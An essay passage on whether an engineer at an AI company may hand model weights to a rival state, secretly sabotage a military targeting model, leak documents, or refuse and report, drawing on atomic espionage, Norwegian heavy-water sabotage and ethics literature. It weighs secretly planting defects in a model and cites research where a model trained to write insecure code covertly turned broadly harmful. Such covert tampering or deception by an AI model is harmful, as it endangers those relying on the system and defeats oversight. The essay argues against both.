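The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The three others include Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had defected but had not been proved a spy, but not Hall. Other estimates at the time varied widely. William Laurence, a science writer quoted in the same report, thought the Soviets had gained between three and ten years. Time's *Problem in Security* doubted that Fuchs could have conveyed much of what he knew, because such abstract knowledge is hard to pass on even in long conversations between experts.

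Historians with access to Soviet records usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. David Holloway concluded in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Their 1949 bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, and in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design. The spies couldn't relieve the Soviet shortage of uranium, and officials distrusted their reports and had scientists check them, which used up some of the time saved. Hall's contribution is hard to isolate because Fuchs described the same method in more detail, though two matching reports were probably easier to believe than one.

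### The balance-of-power argument

Some people think that Hall did the world a favour. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) describes a book by the journalist David Lindorff, who argues that Hall and Fuchs ended the American monopoly and made mutual deterrence possible. An engineer could reason in the same way about giving model weights to a rival state. Her argument would have four premises:

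1. It would be dangerous for one country to have a monopoly.
2. A second holder would restrain the first.
3. The insider is in a position to judge this.
4. No less harmful means would work.

**Is a monopoly dangerous?** The United States dropped two atomic bombs within a month of its first test, so Hall had reason to worry. But it used no more in war during the rest of its four-year monopoly. If Holloway is right, the monopoly would have ended by about 1952 even without the spies, so the case for them depends heavily on what would have happened if it had lasted another year or two. The Korean War began in that period, and Hall later suggested that the United States might have used the bomb against China if it had still been the only country to have it. But Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South a few months after the Soviet test, and some historians think the bomb had made him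 bolder.

A monopoly on very advanced AI could be more dangerous than a few atomic bombs. A state whose models were years ahead might be able to find its rivals' missile submarines or break into their command systems, and so escape the deterrence that restrains it now. But nobody has such a monopoly, since several American companies build comparable models and Chinese companies build capable ones. An engineer who gave away her employer's weights today would therefore narrow a lead rather than end a monopoly.

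An engineer who gives a model's weights to the other side can't count on the second holder to restrain the first. Nuclear weapons deter because each side can still retaliate after an attack, but a copy of a model doesn't guarantee that ability. Being able to break into a rival's power grid doesn't protect a country's own grid. The new holder may also behave worse than the old one, for example by using the model to track dissidents or attack a smaller neighbour, and the engineer can't recall the weights if it does.

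Parity may also make both sides hurry. In January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet test, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a simple mathematical model of how this could happen with AI. In the model, precautions slow a team down, and the fastest team wins. A team far ahead can be careful and still win, but one with a close rival is tempted to cut its precautions.

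Any balance would also be brief. The bomb design that Fuchs and Hall described would still work today, but a frontier model can fall behind within months, so the engineer would have to keep stealing to maintain parity. Some of the harm would last longer, because the recipient could study the weights to improve its own models, and a model that can help make a biological weapon keeps that ability after better models appear.

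**Can an insider judge?** Hall understood implosion far better than most diplomats did, but the success of his plan depended on how Stalin would behave. In another statement given for *Bombshell*, he admitted that he had been inexperienced and too sure of himself, and had misjudged the nature of the Soviet state, though he was not ashamed of what he did. Similarly, an AI engineer may know exactly what her employer's model can do, but not how close rivals are or what a foreign government plans to do with the model.

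**Was there another way?** The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also feared an arms race. He urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the project, and the FBI monitored him for it, according to The Nation. Bohr failed, which helps Hall's defenders, but he left the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Rotblat resigned and then spent decades bringing scientists from both sides together to reduce the nuclear danger. An engineer who fears an AI monopoly can likewise quit, argue in public for a treaty or international inspections, or take her evidence to Congress. These methods are slow and may not work, but they do much less damage if she is wrong.

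The closest published arguments about AI defend open release or shared access, not secret transfers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in July 2024 that publishing weights would prevent a few companies from concentrating power and would help large institutions keep smaller bad actors in check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry that whoever controls the best AI could seize power in their own country, and recommend giving several institutions access to it. By contrast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if China stole the weights of leading American models, the United States would lose the lead it needs to slow down for safety. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that one state could dominate the rest, as Hall feared, but still recommends that developers guard their weights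 closely.

Zuckerberg's argument helps the engineer less than it may seem to, because giving weights to one government still leaves everyone else, including her fellow citizens, without them. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that whoever is ahead would use the lead for safety. If her employer is already cutting its precautions, she has a good reason to report it, but giving a competitor the same model would not restore those precautions.

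### Fabre's case for treason

The philosopher Cécile Fabre starts from people's rights rather than the balance between states. In *Espionage Ethics and Law*, she holds that espionage is justified, and sometimes obligatory, but only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, which are rights to the freedoms and resources people need to lead flourishing lives. On the same ground, she defends treason, by which she means passing official secrets to a foreign power without permission.

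Fabre agrees that treason is presumptively wrong. The traitor might betray her fellow citizens' trust, break an undertaking to keep secrets, and harm institutions whose benefits she accepts. But Fabre thinks treason can sometimes be justified. Suppose a man learns that his business partner plans to assault an innocent person as part of their venture. He may leave the business, and he may also warn the victim, because he doesn't owe his partner silence. Fabre thinks an official's oath doesn't oblige her to conceal grave wrongs, just as a promise to a Mafia boss wouldn't.

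She sets demanding conditions:

- The traitor's government is violating fundamental rights, or helping someone else to do so.
- The secret will help the recipient prevent this.
- The traitor has good evidence that the recipient will use it justly.
- She doesn't have a stronger obligation to someone else, such as relatives whom her government would send to a labour camp.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, had reason to expect the British to use his information well. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, had no comparable reason to trust Stalin's government, and Fuchs and Hall were in much the same position. Fabre also requires stronger evidence if the two countries are allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1944, because an ally is less likely to need protection.

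Treason can even be a duty, because people sometimes have to help the victims of serious wrongs, and information may be the help those victims need. Fabre doesn't think morality normally requires someone to accept a high risk of execution, torture or a long prison sentence. But it can require more of people who are partly responsible for the wrong, much as it does in Davis's account of whistleblowing.

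Under these conditions, giving away model weights would be very hard to justify. Weights are a general tool, so handing them over doesn't prevent any particular violation and may make others possible. A warning that a targeting system has marked a crowded hospital fits Fabre's account much better. Even then, the engineer should ask whether an official with power to stop the strike, or a humanitarian organisation, could protect the patients without otherwise helping an opposing army.

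### Loyalty, promises and democratic authority

In *Against Treason*, Westeren argues that Fabre hasn't fully explained what is wrong with treason. Most citizens have made no promise to keep state secrets and have few definite expectations of one another, so trust and promises mainly explain why treason by officials is wrong. It also isn't obvious why harming institutions is worse if one benefits from them. Westeren's answer is that people need a reasonably just state to meet important obligations to each other, and a traitor undermines their ability to do so. On this view treason is still only presumptively wrong, which leaves room for Fabre's exceptions, but a traitor would need stronger reasons to justify it.

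The objection from promises is strong against the engineer. Even if she needn't keep a promise that would conceal a massacre, she has also promised to protect ordinary secrets, and the company's wrongdoing doesn't make its model weights evidence of a crime. She might reply that, as a foreigner, she owes the United States no loyalty, but Fabre thinks a long-term resident who enjoys the benefits of membership in a society can betray it too.

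Other critics appeal to democracy. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people can have a duty to carry out even some unjust orders if the orders come from a fair democratic procedure. Youngjae Lee, a legal scholar, compares treason to vigilantism, because a private person takes over decisions about national security that belong to the state. Fabre replies to Estlund that even democracies often go to war or sell arms without much scrutiny. She replies to Lee that, by his reasoning, the French people who joined the Allies against the Vichy government also acted wrongly.

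These replies work best when the government is already committing grave wrongs, but Hall acted because of something his government might do after the war. If a citizen may give a foreign power her country's most dangerous technology because of a forecast, elected officials can hardly control that technology, and citizens with opposite forecasts could claim the same right.

### What orders do and don't excuse

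Someone who decides against helping a foreign state still has to decide whether to keep working for her own. On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer defends, soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight if they obey the rules of war, and political leaders are responsible for whether the war is just. Renzo's *Political Authority and Unjust Wars* names Jeff McMahan as the most prominent philosopher to reject this view. In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan argues that people who fight for an unjust cause act wrongly even if they follow the rules, much as a robber gains no right to shoot a guard who draws a gun. He argues that orders don't make their conduct permissible. Threats or honest mistakes may reduce their blame, but he thinks soldiers rely on such excuses too easily.

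Renzo takes a position between the two. On this view, orders from a legitimate state acting in good faith create an obligation to obey, but the obligation not to help kill innocent people can outweigh it.

McMahan's argument also applies to civilians, because they too can contribute to an unjust war. An engineer who improves target selection contributes far more directly than someone who only pays taxes, so she can't excuse herself by saying that her manager assigned the task. If she has good reason to think the war unjust, she should stop, but that doesn't mean she should help the enemy, whose aims or methods may also be unjust. Rotblat stopped contributing when he no longer believed in the project's purpose, and doing so didn't require him to trust Stalin.

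### The unilateralist's curse

Secret transfers may happen too often even if every insider means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when several people can each take an action alone, it happens if even one of them overestimates its benefits enough. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic judgement rather than the average one. Auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

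Suppose 20 insiders could each give a rival a model's weights, and that this would do more harm than good. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial, and acts if she reaches that conclusion. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one hands over the weights is about 64%. In general, with *N* people who each have a chance *p* of error, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

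| Insiders able to act | Each has a 1% chance of error | Each has a 5% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99% |

The Manhattan Project employed about 200,000 people, but only a few hundred could have given the Soviets sweeping information, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. If 300 people were in that position and each had just a 1% chance of doing it, the chance that at least one would was about 95%. Fuchs and Hall both passed information to the Soviets, without knowing about each other.

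These calculations are illustrative. Nobody has measured the 5%, and many people who favour a transfer won't risk prison for it. Colleagues also read the same news and influence one another, so their errors are not fully independent. This usually lowers the chance that at least one person acts, but raises the chance that several make the same mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their reasoning, follow existing laws and institutions, or hold a vote. If they can't safely talk, each can imagine how the others would vote. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others could also act should act only if her estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. The engineer might think she is the only one brave enough to act, when in fact her colleagues have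 considered the same step and found good reasons against it.

It is harder to say who should vote. Hall's colleagues would presumably have voted against him, but Soviet citizens, who had as much at stake, might have supported him. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the vote should perhaps include everyone affected, but that would make it much easier to imagine a vote that produces the answer one wants.

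### Does this count against refusing or speaking out?

The same calculation applies in reverse when any one person can block something good. If a valuable defensive project needed all 20 engineers, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it would fail 64% of the time. Most refusals don't stop a project, because the employer can assign the work to someone else. Rotblat's departure, for example, didn't stop the bomb. An engineer who refuses because she doesn't want to take part in killing is also deciding about her own conduct, which she can do without claiming to know what is best for everyone. Only someone whose refusal could stop a project needs to give her colleagues' disagreement as much weight as someone considering a transfer should.

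A public warning is more like a transfer if it reveals secrets, because one person's decision overrides everyone else's silence. Schubert (2022) lists leaks about weapons technology among the leading examples of the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a possible objection to their principle. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against Ellsberg, though a wider vote that included outsiders might have supported him. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that acting alone has usually benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede this may be true, but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that fear of authority used to suppress independent action more than it does now.

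The warning's content makes a large difference. If an engineer says publicly that her company has weakened its safety tests, without revealing technical secrets, other people can question her evidence and the company can answer. A mistaken accusation may still hurt the company, but nobody has to act on it. If she publishes the model's weights to prove her point, the release can't be undone even if the public decides she was wrong.

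## Can sabotage be justified?

A saboteur gives nothing to a rival, so most of the arguments against handing over model weights don't apply to her. But she too overrules everyone else on her own judgement, often without their noticing. People also use the word "sabotage" for acts that vary greatly in harm. Émile Pouget, a French anarchist who recommended sabotage to workers in the early twentieth century, used it for acts such as cutting cloth to the wrong pattern, following every rule so strictly that work slowed down, and telling the public about the boss's dishonest practices (Delmas 2026, *Civil and Uncivil Disobedience*).

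### Damage, deception and danger

Sabotage can involve damage to property, deception of colleagues and danger to people who rely on the system. Each raises a different objection.

Damaging property wrongs the owner, who loses money and time. This is usually the least serious objection to sabotage, because owners can often repair or replace what they lose and have a weaker claim to property they use to harm others.

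An engineer who secretly corrupts her own work deceives her colleagues, and this wrongs them even if the damage is slight because a tester catches the flaw the next morning. They build on her work because they assume she is trying to make it succeed, and she uses their honest work for a plan they never agreed to.

The most serious objection to sabotage is that it can endanger people. Soldiers who use a system and civilians who live near its targets can't protect themselves from a fault they don't know about. In 1983 the environmental group Earth First! drove metal spikes into trees in Oregon to make them dangerous to cut. The activists announced this and marked some of the trees with yellow ribbons, because they wanted to keep loggers away without hurting them. In 1987 a saw at a Californian mill hit a spike that nobody had warned the workers about, and the broken blade nearly killed a man.

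| Act | Damage to property | Deception of colleagues | Danger to people who rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing equipment and waiting for the guards | Yes | No | Usually small, because everyone can see the damage |
| Spiking trees and warning the loggers | Yes | No | Some, if the warning doesn't reach everyone |
| Secretly deleting a training dataset | Yes | Yes | Usually small, because the work stops |
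| Hiding a defect in a targeting model | Yes | Yes | Grave, because officers keep trusting the model |

### The case for uncivil disobedience

Principled lawbreaking is "uncivil" if it lacks one of the usual marks of civil disobedience, for example because the person acts secretly, destroys property or runs from the police. *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* (Lai 2019) argues that anyone who accepts civil disobedience should sometimes accept the uncivil kind too. People have reasons to obey the law, such as supporting fair institutions or protecting others from harm. If a law is bad enough, obeying it no longer serves those purposes, and an illegal but peaceful protest may serve them better. Sometimes a secret or destructive act may serve them better still, and then the same reasons support it.

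Uncivil acts aren't always more harmful than civil ones. Protesters who peacefully occupy an airport runway can disrupt far more lives than a vandal does. Lai also thinks it matters who bears the burden of stopping a wrong, since people responsible for the wrong can fairly bear more of it than bystanders can. Delmas, in *A Duty to Resist*, goes further, arguing that people can have a duty to disobey uncivilly. But she doesn't defend a general right to do so, and thinks each type of act needs its own justification.

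Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar and activist, makes a similar case in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that peaceful protest hasn't cut carbon emissions nearly fast enough, so activists are justified in destroying machines that burn or carry fossil fuels. He accepts that this is violence, but considers it much less serious than hurting people, which he rules out. He also believes militants helped earlier movements by making moderates look reasonable.

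Critics worry that sabotage provokes a harsher response. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, partly because more people were willing to join them. All the campaigns sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence, so the results are little evidence about sabotage of a pipeline or by a single engineer. Still, an AI developer that discovered sabotage would have good reason to watch all its staff more closely and keep known critics away from important work.

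Accountability is a harder problem for defenders of sabotage, because a court can question people who block a road but not a saboteur whom nobody can identify. Delmas answers that secrecy is sometimes the only way to do good, as when someone provides abortions where the law forbids them. But the patient in that example knows what is happening and agrees to it, unlike the people who rely on a sabotaged system.

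Sabotage may also weaken trust between citizens. Delmas thinks this can be worthwhile if a state promises equality but denies it to some people, since visible damage such as a broken window may force the majority to notice the inequality. A hidden defect can't draw attention to it, because the defect works only while nobody notices it.

### Damaging weapons in the open

In January 1996, three women broke into a British Aerospace site in Lancashire and took hammers to a Hawk jet that the company was about to deliver to Indonesia. They believed Indonesia would use the jet against civilians in East Timor, which it had invaded in 1975. They left a video in the cockpit explaining their reasons and stayed until the guards found them. They did about £1.5 million of damage, but a Liverpool jury acquitted them and a fourth woman who had helped plan the action.

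The women deceived no colleagues, and no pilot would have flown the jet without knowing what had happened to it. An employee who secretly weakened a part might also have kept the jet out of East Timor, but might have killed a test pilot in doing so.

The risk of punishment also helps protesters persuade others. In *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, Lai (2021) argues that civil disobedience is a credible signal because it is costly, mainly because the state punishes it. An insider who hides what she did sends no such signal. If investigators catch her, her punishment is weaker evidence of her sincerity because she tried to avoid it.

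### Norway's heavy water

The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme took place in Norway during the Second World War, with a lot of help from insiders. The Vemork power station, near the town of Rjukan, produced heavy water as a by-product of making fertiliser. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen than ordinary water. It can slow down neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which can then make plutonium for a bomb. German scientists depended on it because they had wrongly ruled out graphite, the main alternative, without realising that their samples were impure.

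Germany occupied Norway in 1940 and demanded much more heavy water. Jomar Brun, who ran the hydrogen plant at Vemork, secretly contaminated the process to slow production. In 1942 he escaped to Britain, where he helped the chemist Leif Tronstad plan an attack. That November, British troops tried to reach the plant in gliders, which crashed. Forty-one men died, including survivors whom the Germans executed.

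On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos entered the plant using plans and schedules from an agent inside. They waited to light the fuses until they had found the caretaker's glasses, then blew up the heavy-water equipment and destroyed more than 500 kilograms of heavy water without killing anyone. They left a submachine gun behind to show that British forces were responsible, so that the Germans wouldn't take revenge on local people.

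The Germans repaired the plant by April. In November, American bombers attacked it and killed more than 20 Norwegian civilians. At least 600 of their 711 bombs missed. Norway's government in exile complained that the attack was out of proportion to its purpose. The Germans then decided to move the remaining heavy water to Germany. Part of the route crossed Lake Tinn on the Hydro, a railway ferry that also carried ordinary passengers.

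Knut Haukelid, a commando who had stayed in the area, planned to sink the ferry. Engineers at the plant arranged for the shipment to travel on a Sunday morning, when fewer passengers would be aboard. Haukelid asked his superiors in London whether the result would be worth the likely reprisals, and they told him to go ahead. The night before the crossing, he and two helpers told the ferry's watchman that they were hiding from the Germans, and he let them go below deck, where they planted the explosives. Haukelid thanked the watchman but didn't warn him. Gunnar Syverstad, who worked at the plant, kept his own mother off the ferry by putting a laxative in her food. The saboteurs couldn't warn everyone else without alerting the Germans.

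The Hydro sank in deep water on 20 February 1944. Fourteen Norwegian passengers and crew died, along with four German soldiers, and 29 people survived.

### What the saboteurs knew

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so Allied scientists had reason to fear that Germany would build a bomb first. Most of the saboteurs knew less than the people who sent them. Joachim Rønneberg, who led the 1943 raid, later said he first heard of atomic bombs after Hiroshima.

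Germany was a long way from a bomb. Its leaders had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale, and its scientists never got a reactor to run. A reactor needed about five tonnes of heavy water, but the ferry carried only about half a tonne, and most of the barrels were no more than 1% heavy water. In 2005 an expedition raised one of the barrels, and its contents matched the German records. Kurt Diebner, a leading physicist in the German programme, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for its failure to complete a reactor. Even with a reactor, Germany would probably have needed years to make a bomb.

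Philosophers commonly apply two tests to harm done in defence of others, and Delmas also applies them to destructive protest. An act is necessary if no less harmful option would work as well, taking into account the chance of success and the danger to bystanders. It is proportionate if the harm it prevents is great enough to justify the harm it causes. Harm to innocent people counts for more than harm to those responsible for the wrong.

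The 1943 raid passes both tests easily. Norwegians had no court or election they could use to stop the programme, and the later bombing showed how much worse the main alternative was. Brun's secret contamination also passes, because he mainly deceived an occupying power that had no right to his honest work, and nobody's safety depended on having enough heavy water.

Sinking the ferry is much harder to justify, because 14 of the dead had done nothing wrong. Suppose a German atomic bomb would have killed 100,000 people in London. The sinking would have saved more innocent lives on average than it took if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than 14 in 100,000, or about one in 7,000. Almost any sabotage can pass this kind of calculation if the feared disaster is large enough, so the evidence for the disaster has to be good. Many philosophers would also want much more than a small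 expected gain before allowing anyone to kill bystanders.

The evidence was weaker for the ferry than for the raid. By January 1944, British analysts had concluded that Germany probably wasn't doing large-scale work on a bomb, though American officials were less sure. Haukelid couldn't have known that. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that someone may use force in self-defence on a reasonable but mistaken belief. The same principle supports Haukelid, who questioned the order and relied on people who seemed to know more, but the decision in London is harder to defend.

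### A defect that nobody else knows about

Suppose the engineer secretly alters her targeting model to overlook a type of lorry that both fighters and civilians drive, hoping that fewer people will die. But the model ranks possible targets, so when one disappears from the top of the list, another moves up. Officers who expect 20 targets a day may still get 20, and the evidence against the replacements may be weaker. The model could also miss a lorry carrying rockets towards a town.

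She can't be sure the flaw will affect only the task she meant it to. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling users, and it also began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They didn't study targeting, but their result suggests that training one fault into a model can cause others. Her employer might also reuse the altered model for another purpose, such as identifying hospitals that pilots must avoid.

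Engineers can look for the cause of an ordinary error once somebody reports it, but with sabotage, the only person who knows the cause has a strong reason to keep quiet. If the defect starts killing the wrong people, the saboteur has to choose between confessing and letting it continue. She may not even find out about the deaths, because the results are secret or she has left the company.

If investigators find the flaw, they will probably suspect colleagues who openly opposed the project, and perhaps those with relatives abroad. Honest testers will find it harder to be taken seriously, since a manager may wonder whether the person who reports a fault put it there. Companies that refuse military terms could suffer too. In its dispute with Anthropic, the government could only speculate that a future version of Claude might arrive "poisoned", and a real case of sabotage would make that fear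 much more persuasive.

### Would open withdrawal do as much?

A defender of the engineer could answer that the model will kill innocent people even if she leaves it alone. That may be true, and a model that produced no targets might save lives. But officers would notice and either repair it or return to an older method. The defect will last only if the model still seems useful, and in that case officers will keep acting on its mistakes.

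The defender could also point out that Brun deceived people and was right to. An engineer whose government was committing genocide and imprisoning anyone who refused to help could make the same argument. Even then, she should prefer disabling the system to making it give wrong answers, because people won't act on the output of a system that has stopped working. An American engineer who can refuse, resign or report her concerns is in a very different position from Brun, even if she expects none of these to succeed.

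A more practical defence of sabotage is that openly withdrawing from the work often changes nothing. The insider's employer can give the work to someone else, and if the company itself withdraws, the Pentagon has other suppliers, as it did when Google left Project Maven.

If she wants to avoid taking part in the killing, withdrawal works better than sabotage, because a saboteur has to keep working on the model. If she wants a delay, she may get one by leaving with several colleagues who are hard to replace. Sabotage may not gain much more time, since the Germans had Vemork working again within months after it was sabotaged.

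If she thinks the model is too inaccurate, she can refuse to approve the test results and explain why, which gives her managers or an inspector something to check. Secretly adding a defect would spoil that evidence, because nobody could tell the model's original errors from the ones she added.

Her withdrawal probably won't stop the military from ever using such a system, and a hidden defect will probably fail too, once testers find it or a new model replaces the old one. But if she withdraws and the military uses the system anyway, she won't have caused any of its mistaken killings by tampering with it.

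## Seven acts judged from start to finish

The engineer adapting a model for target selection has seven options, from refusing the task to handing the weights to a rival state. In the table, she works in the United States, acts alone and takes no money. "NDI" means national defense information.

| Act | Information | Recipient | Likely offences and maximum prison term | Protection | Main ethical accounts |
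|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse the task | None | Her manager | None | Title VII, if her belief is religious or moral and the employer can reassign the work | All permit it; McMahan requires it if the war is unjust |
| 2. Resign and criticise | Nothing secret | The public | None | Legal limits on confidentiality agreements | All permit it; Davis may require it |
| 3. Report to an official | Evidence of wrongdoing or danger | An inspector general or Congress | None, if the official may receive it | Section 4701 and California law; trade secret immunity | All permit it; De George and Davis may require it |
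| 4. Share test results | Company secret, perhaps NDI | Private evaluator | Usually none; 10 years if NDI | Almost none | Delmas and Boot permit it as a careful last resort |
| 5. Leak a contract document | Company secret, perhaps NDI | Reporter | Usually none; 10 years if NDI | Almost none in the US; Article 10 in Europe | Delmas and Boot may permit it; for state secrets, Sagar and Walzer demand a graver wrong and a named source |
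| 6. Plant a defect | Weights or training data, altered but not disclosed | Nobody | Computer damage or defective defence material, 10 years; damaging defence material, 20 years | None | Nearly all condemn it where she can refuse openly |
| 7. Hand over weights | Trade secret, perhaps NDI | Foreign government | Economic espionage, 15 years; illegal export, 20 years; life or death if NDI | None | Nearly all condemn it; it fails Fabre's conditions |

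### Refusing, or resigning to speak

If she refuses openly, no file leaves the company, her manager knows at once, and the only harm is usually a delay. If she is the only person who can fix a fault in a model that officers already use, she should write down what her replacement needs to know before she leaves the work.

Resigning and criticising the work is also lawful, but she can't always decide for herself what counts as a secret. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to submit his writing for review but published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from it. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence normally make a similar promise, so an engineer who had such access should submit her article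 for review before publishing it. On Davis's complicity account, her criticism also has to be specific enough to be useful, and the public would learn very little about a targeting model from a statement like "I had ethical concerns".

### Reporting to an official

Suppose the engineer finds that 8 of every 100 vehicles the model identifies as missile launchers are civilian lorries, but her employer has told the Pentagon that the figure is 2. She reports this to the Pentagon's inspector general through a secure channel. Her report is lawful, protected and right because the inspector general is on the statutory list of recipients, she has evidence of a false statement, and an official can check it before anyone acts.

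If the company had reported the true figure and the Pentagon had accepted it, the lorry drivers would face the same danger, but she would lose her strongest legal argument.

The ethical accounts don't draw the line in the same place. De George starts from serious harm and Davis starts from the engineer's own contribution to a wrong, and neither requires anyone to have deceived the customer. She has good reason to report the accepted error rate too, because Congress can change a policy that the Pentagon likes, and little is lost if the officials decide she is mistaken. But her employer may be able to dismiss her for it.

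A legally protected report can also be morally inadequate. Suppose the inspector general closes the case without asking for her data. She has used the channel the statute provides, but officers are still using her code. She should take the complaint to a congressional committee and stop working on the model while she waits, because continuing would add to the wrong she has reported.

### Sharing test results with an evaluator

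Say she measured the errors before her employer had any military contract, so the table is an ordinary company secret. Her managers have twice told her, without explaining why, that the error rate is acceptable. She privately sends the table to a specialist at an outside organisation and asks whether her method is sound.

Her employer can fire and sue her, but she is unlikely to be prosecuted. Her good reasons give her little protection because no whistleblower statute names private evaluators.

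Her moral case is better than her legal one. If the specialist finds a mistake in her method, she can drop the matter before the public hears a false accusation. Bostrom and colleagues advise people who are tempted to act alone to compare their judgement with other people's, and she is doing something similar. The disclosure also reaches far fewer people than a newspaper story would. But companies may give evaluators less access if they expect evaluators to accept leaked results, which would make everyone's safety testing worse.

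She should also ask whether the evaluator needs her table. If her employer sells the general model, the evaluator can buy access and repeat the test with public satellite images. Even suggesting such a test might breach a broad confidentiality agreement, but it would reveal much less than sending the table. If the fault appears only in a version that outsiders can't use, sending the table is easier to justify, and she would be justified in sending the error rates alone, after complaining internally, to someone who has agreed to keep them confidential.

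The verdict changes if she made the table from classified images. An opposing army could learn from it which vehicles the model overlooks, and a private evaluator's computers may be easy to break into. She would risk ten years in prison. The evaluator could be prosecuted too, because the U.S. Code's *Espionage and Censorship* chapter covers people who obtain defence documents knowing that someone took them illegally. Prosecutors would have to show that the evaluator had reason to believe the material was to be used against the United States or to a foreign nation's advantage. A cleared inspector can hire a cleared specialist to answer the same question, so the engineer has no good reason to take this risk.

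### Giving a contract page to a reporter

Voters can usually learn more from a page of contract terms than from a table of errors, and an enemy can usually learn less. Suppose she has a page like the one in the Paris example, with a clause that lets the model send targets to a weapon without human approval. The clause contradicts the company's public assurances. The page is unclassified, and she has complained internally, confirmed that the clause is in force and removed the prices.

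She is probably justified in giving it to a reporter. The company has misled the public about who decides to kill, and she has disclosed only what is needed to correct that. American law still lets the company dismiss her, and probably sue her.

A reporter might get the page lawfully by suing, as The Intercept did, but the terms of the July 2025 agreements took more than a year to become public. Waiting that long is reasonable if the system is still in testing, but much less so if it is already choosing targets.

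If the page is classified, she faces up to ten years in prison, and the jury probably won't hear why she did it. The ethical accounts also disagree more. If the relevant congressional committees have read the clause and accepted it, Sagar would say a private person shouldn't overrule them. Delmas would reply that voters can't debate a practice they don't know about. Delmas's argument is strongest when officials have publicly denied the practice, because the secrecy then protects a false statement as well as a weapon.

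Even then, the engineer should ask whether she needs to hand over the page. She could tell the reporter only that the weapon sometimes acts without approval, and leave out the conditions. This would do less damage and be somewhat harder to prosecute, but also harder for the reporter to verify. She might be morally justified in revealing that one fact if the cleared channels had failed, but a court could still properly convict her under current law. Under the U.S. Code, prosecutors have ten years to bring most such charges.

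### Planting a defect, or handing over the weights

Planting a hidden defect in a model fails on most of the six questions, above all because the insider conceals it from the people who rely on the model when she could have openly refused the work.

Her act could meet the definition of economic espionage even if she never contacted a foreigner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) says the offence includes altering or destroying a trade secret, and that the benefit to the foreign government can be tactical. An engineer who makes the model overlook a foreign army's lorries has altered her employer's secret weights, and she knows which army will benefit. A prosecutor would more naturally charge her with computer damage and sabotage, but could add economic espionage.

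An insider who gives model weights to a rival state commits economic espionage even if nobody recruited her. If the recipient turns out to be an undercover FBI agent, the insider can still be guilty of attempted economic espionage, which has the same maximum sentence. The moral case for giving the weights away fails mainly because they have so many uses and she can't take them back.

### Changing one fact at a time

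**The evaluator is under contract with the company.** Sharing the test results may be part of her job. She needs to check what the contract lets her share and by what means, since the OpenAI researchers' dispute was partly about using Signal. If the contract covers error rates but excludes architecture, she can send the table without the design. She needs the government's permission to share classified results, even if the company agrees.

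**If the document shows a crime,** the wrong is clearer, but she has less reason to go to the press because she can show the page to a lawyer or an official under the trade secret immunity. Several whistleblower laws are also more likely to cover her. Delmas and Boot would therefore expect her to try an official first, unless she has good evidence that it would be useless. If she goes to a reporter, a court may be less willing to enforce her confidentiality agreement.

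**The journalist is foreign.** The ethical verdict barely changes, because a French newspaper can inform American voters too. The legal risk increases in theory, because the U.S. Code's spying provision, Section 794, covers delivery to a foreign government's "subject, or citizen" as well as to its officials. Read literally, this includes an ordinary French reporter. But prosecutors would also have to prove the state of mind the section requires. That would be difficult if she gave the reporter one clause about human approval, and much easier if she revealed the weapon's blind spots.

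**The "rival" is an allied state.** The main espionage laws apply to any foreign government, though an export to an ally is less likely to need a licence. Sentences for helping an ally vary widely. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who sold secrets to Israel, received a life sentence in 1987. Ben-Ami Kadish, a US Army engineer who also helped Israel, pleaded guilty to acting as an unregistered agent and was fined $50,000 in 2009, with no prison term. An ally may do less harm with the weights, but Fabre would ask for stronger evidence that it needs them, and the engineer in this case could urge her own government to share them.

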